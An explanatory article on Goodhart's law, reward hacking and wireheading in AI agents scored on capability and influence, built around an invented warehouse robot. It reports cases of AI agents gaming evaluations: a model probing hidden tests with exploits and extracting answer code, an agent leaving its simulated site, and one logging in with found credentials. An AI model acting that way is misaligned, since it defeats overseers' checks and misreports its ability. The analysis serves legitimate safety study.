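# Goodhart's law and wireheading when AI agents are optimised for capability and influence

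## Capability and influence scores, and the two ways they fail

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once someone optimises the measure. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. It matters in machine learning because training an AI agent largely consists of maximising a measure. Wireheading is a narrower failure, in which an agent raises its score by acting on whatever produces the score. The term comes from 1950s experiments in which rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres kept stimulating themselves and neglected food.

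Both failures can affect capability scores and influence scores, which designers have good reasons to like. A capability score rates how much an agent, or a person it helps, can do. An influence score rates how much an agent affects what others do.

### A robot, two workers and some vocabulary

This example and its numbers are invented. A robot shares a warehouse floor with two workers, Ana and Ben. Ana could in principle do ten jobs, from packing glass to mending pallets, but she can do only six with the tools and parts now at her bench. Ben carries goods to the loading dock and freely chooses among four routes. The robot fetches things, clears aisles and signals with a lamp.

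Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by trial and reward, models such a scene as a Markov decision process. A *state* is everything about the warehouse that affects what happens next, including where the robot stands, which tools lie on Ana's bench, and where Ben is walking. An *action* is what the robot does in a state, such as taking the drill to Ana. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. A *reward* is a number the robot receives at every step, and the *return* is the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. Training changes the policy to raise the expected return.

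The framework assumes that somebody has written down the right reward. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) drop that assumption and distinguish the intended reward, which would get the task done, from the observed reward, which is the number the agent receives. A *true objective* differs from a *proxy* in the same way. The true objective is what the designers want, here a warehouse where Ana and Ben work well and safely. The proxy is the measurable score that training optimises instead.

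The simplest capability score for Ana is the share of the ten jobs she can do right now, which is 6/10, or 0.6. Those six jobs are her *option set*, meaning the outcomes, tasks or goals open to her at that moment. A fuller score would also measure how reliably she can do each job. An influence score for Ben might count how often he changes his choice of route when the robot signals.

### Why anyone optimises ability or influence

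The alternative is a stated goal, such as shipping 400 parcels by five o'clock. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) identify two problems with stated goals. People do not fully know what they want, and optimisation amplifies small differences between what they say and what they want. The parcel quota, for example, doesn't account for Ana's back or the condition of the parcels. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth adds that people use proxies because value is complex and hard to measure. They count steps to measure health, for instance, and citations to measure the quality of research.

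Ability is attractive because it serves many goals. If Ana can do nine jobs instead of six, nobody has to guess which jobs tomorrow's orders will need. Turner and colleagues proved a related formal result in 2021. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) summarises it as showing that optimal policies tend to seek power in most environments and for most reward functions. People usually, and rightly, cite this theorem as a warning. Because ability is useful for many goals, it is sensible to give it to Ana but worrying for the robot to gather it for itself.

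The argument for scoring influence is that agents need it to coordinate. Two movers in one aisle have to respond to each other whatever they are carrying, and a robot cannot coordinate with Ben if he ignores its lamp. This argument is weaker, because a robot that frightens Ben off his route has also changed his behaviour.

### Goodhart's law in four variants

Goodhart's original claim was that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once people rely on it "for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the collapse, and all four can occur in the warehouse.

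*Regressional* Goodhart requires only random error in the measure. If the measure is the goal plus a random error, selecting the highest measure favours both a high goal value and a lucky error. Suppose the designers train twenty policies and count the jobs open to Ana over one shift under each. The average is six and the best policy scores nine. If luck accounts for half the variance, and both the goal and the error are normally distributed, the best estimate of the winner's true value is 7.5. That policy is still the best choice, but its score of nine was too high. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same model and finds only a weak effect for normally distributed errors. But when the error has a power-law tail thicker than that of the goal, measure and goal correlate negatively among the top scores, so selecting harder makes the outcome worse.

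In the *extremal* variant, optimisation leads into conditions where the score no longer tracks the goal as it did before. On ordinary shifts, each extra delivery to Ana's bench opened up more work for her, so the designers included deliveries in the score. A robot trained hard on that score brings forty crates an hour, which bury the bench, and extra deliveries no longer open up more work for her.

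*Causal* Goodhart occurs when an intervention raises a measure without acting on whatever made the measure and the goal rise together. Ben changes route often on smooth shifts because a varied order list causes both. If a robot flashes its lamp to make him change route, it raises the number of changes without making the shift smoother. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the same pattern in language models. If informative answers tend to be long, a learned reward may use length as a feature, and selecting for that reward then produces longer answers that are no better.

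*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second agent with its own aims. Suppose Ben's bonus depends on how often he follows the robot's suggestions. He waits until the robot suggests the route he has already chosen, then follows the suggestion. Manheim and Garrabrant class such responses to incentives as cobra effects, after the (possibly legendary) story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones. The adversary can also be a policy. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a search through a rich enough space of policies may find some that manipulate the proxy themselves, perhaps only after testing ends.

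They add that, as optimisation grows stronger, the variants appear roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. A training run that shows no problems under weak optimisation is therefore poor evidence about what will happen under strong optimisation.

### Did the agent change the task or the measurement?

*Reward hacking* means raising the proxy without advancing the true objective, or while harming it. *Wireheading* is reward hacking in which the agent changes the measurement or reward channel instead of working on the task.

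Suppose the score counts a job as open to Ana when its tools lie within two metres of her bench. The robot drags all ten sets of tools into one heap two metres away, so the score is ten out of ten even though Ana can reach hardly anything. This is reward hacking without wireheading, because the tools moved and the sensors reported their positions correctly, but the formula was bad. The robot is wireheading if it instead tampers with the measurement, for example by peeling off the tags that the sensors read and sticking them to the bench, or by writing a ten into the log. Either would raise the score to ten without changing anything about Ana's work.

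The question matters in practice because the repairs differ. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) derive a formal condition under which tampering beats honest work. They also argue that ordinary reward hacking calls for a better specification of the task, while wireheading calls for a system in which the agent cannot control its reward signal. A better formula for Ana's jobs, for example, would not fix the problem with the tags.

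Researchers draw the line between reward hacking and wireheading differently, and some cases are hard to classify. Everitt and colleagues use the term reward tampering, which excludes gaming a reward function. They divide it into tampering with the program that computes the reward (the log) and tampering with the information that goes into it (the tags). Both count as wireheading here. A well-known gripper robot placed itself between a camera and an object so that the object looked grasped. Africa and Ting classify this as ordinary reward hacking, but it looks much more like tampering with the input, because the gripper changed the camera's image without moving the object. The same goes for the robot in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that triggers a sensor without completing its task. Skalse and colleagues call the distinction somewhat imprecise, since a reward function could in principle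 forbid tampering if the state description included the sensors.

It is also not settled how wireheading fits among the Goodhart variants. The closest case in Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme is metric manipulation, a causal failure they illustrate with a teacher who alters grades. Demski and Garrabrant consider whether wireheading is extremal or causal, and leave open whether it is a fifth type. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, conjecture that agents above some capability threshold move from gaming within an evaluation to degrading the evaluation itself. They support this with only a partial analysis, so the threshold remains a hypothesis.

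### Why a safe proxy is so rare

The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* counts a proxy as misspecified whenever it does not preserve the true objective's ranking of outcomes. Skalse and colleagues set a weaker requirement, which allows ties. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if the proxy ranks some policy above another and the true reward ranks them the other way round. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is *unhackable*, and raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return.

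"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a household robot with three equally important rooms to clean. If the proxy gives one point for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, so the proxy is hackable. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom and omits only the kitchen, no choice of rooms scores higher than a better one. But that holds only if the robot doesn't choose at random. If it can, then on this same proxy a policy that cleans just the attic (proxy 1, true value 1) scores higher than a better policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten (proxy 0.9, true value 1.9).

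More generally, over the set of all stationary policies, those whose action probabilities depend only on the current state, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rates every policy the same. Each policy can be described by how often it visits each combination of state and action, with later visits discounted. Its expected return is linear in those counts, with the rewards as weights, so each reward function defines a direction in the space of counts. If the proxy and the true reward define different directions and the policy can vary its probabilities freely, some small change to the policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. Restricting attention to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not help. If only a finite list of policies is permitted, useful unhackable proxies always exist, though finding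 one may be difficult.

The definition is strict, arguably too strict according to the paper itself. If a pair is hackable, a bad step exists, but training may never take it. In 2022, Pan and colleagues deliberately built faulty rewards for nine settings, and optimisation led to reward hacking in five of them.

Neth uses a small example, based on a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, to show that the harm from maximising a proxy depends on the starting point. True value is happiness plus beauty, *x* + *y*. Neither can fall below zero, and resources limit the two by 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. The proxy is *x* alone, so maximising it leads to about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. That is a clear loss from a start of three units each, a total of 6, but a slight gain from a start of two each, a total of 4. Neth concludes that maximising a proxy ends below the status quo when the present state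 already holds some unmeasured good whose complete loss nothing else could make up for. A warehouse with a tolerable safety record plausibly meets that condition.

Wang and Huang reach a similar conclusion from the economics of incentives. An agent with limited effort puts no more, and usually less, into the unmeasured aspects of its work than the designers would choose. Tools make this worse, because ten tools already form 45 pairs that may interact, and an evaluation that grows only in proportion to the number of tools falls behind the number of pairs. Their model assumes that the evaluation signal itself has some influence on the agent's behaviour, so it mainly adds the direction in which effort drifts.

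### Entropy, mutual information and KL divergence

Many capability scores, influence scores and penalties rest on three quantities from information theory. All three can be expressed in bits.

*Entropy* measures how uncertain an outcome is. For probabilities *p*, it is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p*. If Ben picks each of his four routes a quarter of the time, the entropy is 2 bits, and two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the one he took. If he takes one route 70% of the time out of habit and each of the others 10%, the entropy drops to about 1.36 bits. He still has four routes, but he spreads his choices less evenly, which is easy to confuse with having fewer of them.

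*Mutual information* is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For example, if the robot's lamp shows green or amber with equal probability, Ben might pick evenly between routes 1 and 2 on green and between routes 3 and 4 on amber. Someone who can't see the lamp has 2 bits of uncertainty about his route, and someone who can see it has 1 bit, so the lamp and the route share 1 bit of information. If Ben ignores the lamp, they share none. Mutual information is the same whether the lamp helps or scares him. *Empowerment*, a common basis for capability scores, is the largest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry into its future states.

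*Kullback-Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Suppose an earlier, trusted version of the robot offers Ana a tool half the time and waits half the time, while the newly trained version offers 90% of the time and waits 10%. The divergence of the new policy from the old is 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. Swapping the two policies gives about 0.74 bits, so KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense. It is zero if the policies are identical and infinite if the new policy ever takes an action that the old one never takes.

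### The order of work

Designers first choose the capability and influence scores, then look for ways to game them, preferably on paper, where they can work through an exploit such as piling up tools without running the robot. Next they decide how to measure the scores. The measurements should record changes in the world, not the robot's own reports or any signal it can write to. Before training, the designers also set aside whole families of related tasks for testing only, because a policy may do well on familiar tasks for the wrong reasons. They then add penalties for departing from a trusted reference policy and for the new policy's complexity. These come late because they limit how hard training pushes on a proxy but don't improve the proxy. Finally, the designers run all the checks together on the same policy, since fixing one problem can create another.

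## Choosing a capability score

The designers of the warehouse robot need a number for how much Ana can do. They could write a list of tasks and count successes, which is how most people test AI agents too. Or they could measure how much control Ana has over what happens next. A list ties the score to work somebody wants done, but it covers only the tasks the designers thought of. Because a measure of control doesn't depend on a list, it also counts kinds of control that nobody wants.

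### Success rate over a set of tasks

For *n* tasks, where *p*ᵢ is the chance of success at task *i*, the success rate is (*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ)/*n*. Ana's first score of 0.6 treated each of ten jobs as possible or impossible. If she finishes each of her six jobs nine times in ten, a rate that allows for reliability is 0.54. (All warehouse numbers in this section are again invented.)

Each attempt takes one run, and a precise score needs many attempts. With 100 attempts and a true success rate of one half, the standard error is five percentage points, and halving it takes 400 attempts in total. Somebody also has to write the tasks and a checker for each.

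The rate also depends on how much the tester spends. A review of capability metrics by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, points out that a score at one fixed budget is adequate only if results level off as spending grows. Results often keep improving instead. The review cites AlphaCode, a program-writing system whose accuracy rose from nearly zero on a single try to over 15% with a thousand retries and over 30% with a million. One fix is to divide the cost of an attempt by its chance of success, so an attempt that costs $2 and works 40% of the time costs $5 per success.

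The easiest way to game a success rate is to satisfy the checker without doing the task. If a sensor counts a pallet as mended when no broken board sticks out, the robot can saw off the broken ends. Training on the test tasks also inflates the score, so a later section covers task families kept out of training.

### METR's time horizon

A success rate has no natural unit, since scoring 60% on easy tasks is a different achievement from scoring 60% on hard ones. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposes measuring capability in human time. A model's *50% time horizon* is how long humans typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

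METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Finally it fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 1 on short tasks to near 0 on long ones:

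P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the time a human takes to complete a task, β sets how steeply the curve falls, and *h* is the horizon, the task length at which the model's success rate is 50%. With a hypothetical horizon of two hours and a β of 0.7, the model would succeed on 67% of one-hour tasks and 80% of half-hour tasks.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long the model can work unattended. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than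 the staff who normally do such work.

An evaluation takes about a thousand runs and at least one to two weeks, partly because several people review the runs that look like reward hacks. The resulting estimate is still rough. In a January note on the metric's limits, METR (2026) estimated that the error has historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and is larger for the latest models. It also reported horizons 40 to 100 times lower for visual computer use than for software and research tasks. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable on this set of tasks, because few of the tasks are hard enough.

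Because the suite has few long tasks, the horizon is easy to move. *How to game the METR plot* argues that, because METR assumes a logistic curve, a new model that solves just one more task is almost guaranteed to continue the trend. The post also suggests that one developer's reluctance to train on cybersecurity may explain its models' low accuracy on tasks of two to four hours. If so, a developer could lengthen the horizon with little effort by training on the few topics that the long tasks cover.

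### One set of runs, three horizons

The fit depends on somebody labelling each run a success or a failure. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task forbids as cheating. On one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

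If METR counts the cheating runs as failures, which is its usual practice, the horizon is 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). If it discards them, the estimate is 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours). If it counts them as successes, the estimate exceeds 270 hours. METR considers none of these a robust measurement.

None of the three labels is neutral. Marking a run as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, but nobody knows whether it could, because it cheated instead. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. Accepting them measures how well the model gets past a checker, which is a real ability but not the one METR set out to test. METR adds that the prompt and the wording of a task can change how often a model cheats, so even the honest part of the score depends on the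 instructions.

This is a serious problem for success rates as proxies in general. A success rate is a good proxy only to the extent that passing the check means the agent has done the task, and a more capable agent will tend to find more ways to pass without doing the task. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, but it based that judgment on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend.

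By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such capabilities were also getting harder to measure. METR had by then added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Using human judges makes tasks like these harder to pass with a trick, but judges cost more than an automatic check, and a model can learn to please them.

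Longer tasks don't help measure capability once an agent beats people at every task length. METR's review discusses an *expenditure horizon*, the largest budget at which an agent still matches or beats a human given the same money. This horizon has no finite value for an agent that beats people at every budget. A simpler ratio, the human's cost of reaching a fixed result divided by the agent's, still works for such an agent.

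### Working out empowerment by hand

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 as a measure that needs no list of tasks. They noticed that a bacterium in rich sugar, a high-ranking chimpanzee and a person with money have something in common, which is more possible next moves. Their measure is the *channel capacity* between actions and later sensory input, and many later authors use later states instead. Channel capacity is a term from communications engineering for the most information that one end of a line can send to the other:

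Empowerment = max over *p*(*a*) of *I*(*A*; *S*′)

*A* is the action, *S*′ is the later state, and *I* is the mutual information between them. The maximum is over every probability distribution on the actions.

Suppose Ana can bring about any one of *k* outcomes with certainty. Knowing her action then removes all uncertainty about the outcome, so the mutual information equals the outcome's entropy. The entropy is largest when she picks all *k* equally often, which gives log₂ *k* bits, so doubling her options adds one bit. Six jobs give her 2.58 bits and nine give 3.17.

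Now suppose the robot shakes the parts bins so hard that Ana's bench ends up in one of a hundred layouts at random, whatever she does. The uncertainty about the layout is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, and knowing Ana's action removes none of it, so her empowerment is 6.64 − 6.64 = 0. A count of reachable states would rise from 6 to 100, so a robot trained on that count would learn to scramble her bench.

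Partial control gives an intermediate score. If Ana chooses between two kits and the conveyor brings the wrong one a tenth of the time, her empowerment is 0.53 bits instead of 1.

An agent's empowerment depends on what it knows as well as on its tools. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, give the example of a small maze with cheese in one arm and an electric shock in the other, placed at random. The agent can enter the left or right arm, which it can't then leave, or go to a cue that shows which arm holds the cheese. At the start, left and right both lead to cheese or shock with even odds, so they count as one move. The agent can choose only between an arm and the cue, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment. Inside an arm it has 0 bits. After seeing the cue, it can choose the cheese, the shock or the cue again, which gives it log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. In the warehouse,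 the robot could raise Ana's empowerment by telling her which crate holds the glass.

The result also depends on what counts as a different outcome. A widely used software version of the same maze records the agent's position, its reward and the context separately, which makes 24 possible observations. Each move then leads to observations that no other move produces, so empowerment is already at its maximum before the agent has learned anything.

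This dependence makes the score easy to exploit. The robot gives Ana a dial with 1,000 settings that does nothing except show its setting. She can combine each of her six jobs with any setting, which lets her choose among 6,000 outcomes with certainty. That adds almost 10 bits, while all ten jobs in the warehouse would give her only 3.32 bits without the dial. Jacob Cannell describes a sensory version in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, which proposes that safe AI should maximise human empowerment. If the score measures an agent's control over its own input, the agent can get a nearly perfect score by running a command that echoes text back or by standing in front of a mirror. Cannell's remedy is to measure control over states of the world. That prevents the mirror exploit but not the dial exploit, because the dial's setting is a state of the world.

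Exact computation requires the probability of every outcome for every sequence of actions, and five actions over ten steps already give 9.8 million sequences. An exact score can also mislead, because it counts outcomes that the agent has no practical way to find. Cannell points out that typing some fairly short string of characters today would give the typist control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Channel capacity counts that money as within reach, although nobody can work out the string. Wilson and colleagues call this kind of score *potential* empowerment, as opposed to the *actual* empowerment that remains once an agent's goals narrow its choices. For example, a footballer in front of an open goal could send the ball anywhere, but has little actual empowerment because they will only shoot.

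### POWER, an average over possible goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, the paper whose later version contains the power-seeking theorem, measure how well an agent could do at many different goals. They define the POWER of a state *s* as:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over *R* of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Each *R* is a possible goal that assigns a reward to every state. *V*\*(*s*) is the best return available from *s* under that goal, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the discount on later rewards. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can't affect. The factor in front turns a sum over time into an average per step.

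Suppose the rewards are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. A dead end has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can move to either of two places and stay there has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. With *k* such places the value is *k*/(*k* + 1), so Ana's six jobs give 6/7, or 0.86. Random outcomes don't raise POWER, because an agent that can't choose between them gets the average of a single draw.

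The table compares four invented situations, on the assumption that Ana can keep whatever outcome she selects.

| Ana's situation | Share of ten jobs | Count of reachable states | Empowerment (bits) | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six jobs, freely chosen | 0.6 | 6 | 2.58 | 0.86 |
| Nine jobs, freely chosen | 0.9 | 9 | 3.17 | 0.90 |
| One of 100 layouts at random | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Six jobs and the useless dial | 0.6 | 6,000 | 12.55 | 1.00 (rounded) |

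Only the share of named jobs is unaffected by the dial. Designers can make POWER unaffected too by choosing goals under which the dial's setting never matters, which returns it to 0.86. But choosing the goals requires the same judgment as writing a task list. Turner and colleagues note that POWER is sensitive to this choice, since some distributions of goals give even a dead end the highest possible value. They also say that POWER gives intuitive results in cases where empowerment doesn't. POWER is preferable to empowerment here because its formula explicitly represents what people might want.

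POWER takes a lot of computation, because a thousand sampled goals mean a thousand planning problems, and a computer must be able to find the best solution to each. It also assumes that Ana acts optimally. A robot can therefore raise her POWER by filling a cabinet with tools and leaving the combination lock on, even if she doesn't know the combination, because an optimal policy opens the lock on the first try. Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham have built a related power metric for humans, discussed in the section on removing options.

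### Estimating empowerment for language-model agents

Two web pages with different words may describe the same state, so counting how often each of a browsing agent's actions leads to each page is impractical. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) avoids this problem with EELMA, a method that works from recordings of what an agent saw and did.

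A pretrained language model first turns each observation and action into a list of numbers, so that differently worded descriptions of the same state end up close together. EELMA then picks a moment in a recording and an observation a random distance later in the same recording. A neural network learns to pick out this later observation from decoys taken from other recordings, once given only the present observation and once given the action as well. The difference between its scores in the two cases estimates how much the action reveals about the future, and EELMA averages that difference over all the recordings.

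The result is what Song and colleagues call *effective* empowerment. It measures information under the choices the agent actually makes instead of taking the maximum, as the original definition does, so an agent gets no credit for the possibility of guessing a cryptocurrency key. The score is an estimate that can be biased when the number of decoys is limited. It is sometimes negative, which true mutual information never is.

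Song and colleagues first tested EELMA where they could calculate the true values, in small grid mazes and in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods. EELMA's estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with those values. When they reworded the observations at random, direct counting in the grid was off by 0.30 bits on average and EELMA by 0.05. Empowerment also rose and fell with the agents' ability. In the grid, it fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01 when agents had to act without first writing out their reasoning.

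They then tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and a Qwen model on WebArena, a set of simulated websites. In three of its four domains, empowerment and reward correlated at 0.83 to 0.94. In the fourth, online shopping, the relationship was flat, possibly because the hard part was reasoning about prices, not navigating the site. With all four domains pooled, the correlation was only 0.39. On τ-bench, a customer-service test, it was 0.71, and measures that simply count variety did much worse. These results are encouraging but tentative, because so few models were tested.

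The exceptions matter more for anyone who wants to train on the score. In 40% of its runs, the Qwen model left the simulated Reddit for outside websites, including the real Reddit. This gave it many new pages to visit and a high empowerment score, but it failed its tasks. In the retail half of τ-bench, where every model failed at least 93% of the time, the ranking reversed. Smaller models invented invalid commands that each produced a different error message, and EELMA counted this variety as control.

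In another test, a website contained a hidden username and password. GPT-4o found them and logged in on 137 of 182 attempts, and its estimated empowerment jumped when it typed valid credentials. Song and colleagues suggest using such jumps to spot an agent that is gaining access it shouldn't have. But if an agent were trained to raise its empowerment, the same jump would reward it for finding passwords. Song and colleagues warn that optimising for empowerment can encourage "metric gaming or unsafe exploration", and they recommend using it together with task success and explicit safety checks. They didn't train any agent to raise its empowerment, so they measured the correlations when Goodhart's law was least likely to apply.

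### Does empowerment resist Goodhart's law?

Cannell thinks empowerment resists Goodhart's law better than any other objective. His argument starts from *instrumental convergence*, the idea that very different goals require the same means, such as money, knowledge and staying alive. The further ahead an agent plans, the more its early steps resemble those of agents with other goals. Empowerment measures those shared means directly, so in his view it stays closer than any other proxy to almost any reasonable goal as optimisation gets stronger. He claims this for all four of Manheim and Garrabrant's Goodhart variants, but allows that any usable approximation of empowerment might be open to Goodhart's law, depending on the details.

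The best-known objection comes from an experiment by Du and colleagues in 2020. They trained a copilot to help people land a simulated spacecraft, with a reward that combined success at the game with the pilot's empowerment. When empowerment had too much weight, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, because a craft can go in more directions in the air than on the ground. Critics of Cannell's proposal see a general problem, because people often want to give up options, as when a tourist boards a submarine or a protester has herself tied to a tree.

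Cannell answered that the copilot did help at other settings, and that the game is too short to test his claim. If fuel ran out and the pilot had years to live after the mission, landing would keep the pilot's options open. He also conceded that empowerment covers only the long-term part of what people want. For the rest he would use learned human values, which is why his title includes the word "almost".

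Commenters under *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* also argued that, over the long term, an AI that maximised a person's empowerment would want her to pile up resources and never spend them, and might prefer her to become hungrier for power. Cannell suggested matching the AI's discount rate to the human's. He also thought a very capable AI would find it easier to earn wealth for people than to brainwash them into earning it. Critics replied that no planning horizon is right for everything, because a short one leads to hovering and a long one to hoarding.

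Some of this dispute is about approximations. Hovering comes mostly from the short horizon, and Cannell's answer to it is good. EELMA's negative values come from the estimator. But in the cryptocurrency example, the exact quantity is misleading, and a rough estimate based on real behaviour does better.

The hoarding objection applies even if empowerment is calculated perfectly. Suppose Ana wants to glue together a wooden toy for Ben's daughter. Gluing the boards lowers Ana's empowerment, because they can't become anything else afterwards and the toy opens up no further work for her. A robot maximising her empowerment would therefore have a reason to hide the glue. The useless dial would also remain a problem under perfect calculation, and the Qwen model would probably still score high, because it really did control which outside pages it visited.

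Instrumental convergence doesn't remove this problem. It is the claim that agents with different goals gather similar means, and Turner and colleagues' theorem supports a version of it for an agent pursuing its own goals. But agents with different goals use those means differently, and whether people get what they wanted depends on that use. Empowerment is a hackable proxy by Skalse and colleagues' definition, since a robot that hides the glue scores higher than one that lets Ana finish the toy. Empowerment may still be harder to game than a parcel quota, a weaker and more believable claim than that it is nearly immune to gaming.

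For the warehouse, the designers could sensibly train the robot on how reliably Ana can do the ten named jobs, with people checking a sample of the results. They can also calculate her empowerment, without rewarding the robot for it, and look into any sudden change. A good score for Ana would still leave out Ben, whose tools the robot may have taken to her bench. Harm to bystanders like him is considered when choosing an influence score.

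## Choosing an influence score

The designers gave the robot a lamp so that it could affect what Ben does, and they need a number for how well it manages. Counting his changes of route won't do, because he would have made some of them anyway. A better score compares what Ben does with what he would have done if the robot had acted differently. Researchers have built several scores of this kind. They measure the size of an effect, and mostly leave out whether it is good for the person on the receiving end. (The warehouse numbers in this section are again invented.)

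### Rewarding a change in someone else's action

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add a bonus to an agent's ordinary reward when its action changes what another agent is likely to do. For the robot and Ben, the bonus at each step takes four calculations:

1. Find the probability that Ben takes each route, given the signal the robot actually showed.
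2. Swap that signal for each of the others the robot could have shown, hold everything Ben sees and remembers fixed, and find the probabilities again.
3. Average the results over all the signals, weighting each by how likely the robot was to show it. This gives Ben's behaviour as it looks to someone who can't see the lamp.
4. Take the KL divergence of the first set of probabilities from the average.

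With several other agents, the divergences add up. In symbols, the bonus for agent *k* is:

*c*ₖ = sum over other agents *j* of D_KL[ *p*(*a*ⱼ | *a*ₖ, *s*) ‖ Σ_ã *p*(*a*ⱼ | ã, *s*) *p*(ã | *s*) ]

Here *a*ₖ is the action the agent took, ã runs over the actions it might have taken, and *s* is the other agent's situation. The total reward is α times the task reward plus β times the bonus, where the designers choose α and β.

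Suppose the lamp now shows green nine times in ten and amber once in ten, and Ben responds as before, taking route 1 or 2 on green and route 3 or 4 on amber. Averaged over both colours, he takes routes 1 and 2 with probability 0.45 each and routes 3 and 4 with probability 0.05 each. Showing green earns a bonus of log₂(0.5/0.45), or 0.15 bits, and showing amber earns log₂(0.5/0.05), or 3.32 bits. The average bonus is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits, which is the mutual information between the lamp and the route.

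The same holds in general. Mutual information is the sum, over all pairs of actions, of *p*(*a*ⱼ, *a*ₖ) log [*p*(*a*ⱼ, *a*ₖ) / (*p*(*a*ⱼ) *p*(*a*ₖ))]. The joint probability *p*(*a*ⱼ, *a*ₖ) equals *p*(*a*ₖ) *p*(*a*ⱼ | *a*ₖ), so *p*(*a*ₖ) cancels inside the logarithm and leaves:

*I*(*A*ⱼ; *A*ₖ) = Σ *p*(*a*ₖ) D_KL[ *p*(*a*ⱼ | *a*ₖ) ‖ *p*(*a*ⱼ) ]

The divergence on the right is the bonus for one action, and the sum averages it over the agent's own actions. Jaques and colleagues therefore describe influence as a social form of empowerment, with another agent's action in place of the future state. They reward the single-action term so that the agent can learn which of its actions had the effect. They add that whether training ends with high mutual information depends on how the learning goes.

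In the basic version, the training program reads the other agents' policies directly, and the influencing agents have to move first. A later version drops both conditions by having each agent learn to predict what the others will do and use those predictions to calculate its own bonus. An agent gets the bonus only for influencing agents it can see, since its predictions about the rest are poor.

### What the influence reward achieved

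Jaques and colleagues tested the bonus with five agents in two games where selfish play earns an agent more reward in the short run, but everyone does better if all cooperate. Each apple is worth one point. In *Cleanup*, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and an agent can't pick apples while it cleans. In *Harvest*, apples grow back faster when more of them remain nearby, so greedy picking destroys the supply. The table gives the group's total reward at the end of training.

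| Training method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 89 | 485 |
| Penalty for unequal rewards (the earlier best) | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with learned predictions of others | 392 | 588 |

Every version of the influence reward did much better than ordinary training, though none beat the earlier method in both games. Unlike the influence reward, that method needs each agent to see the others' rewards. The figures come from the best settings found in a search, with five random starts each.

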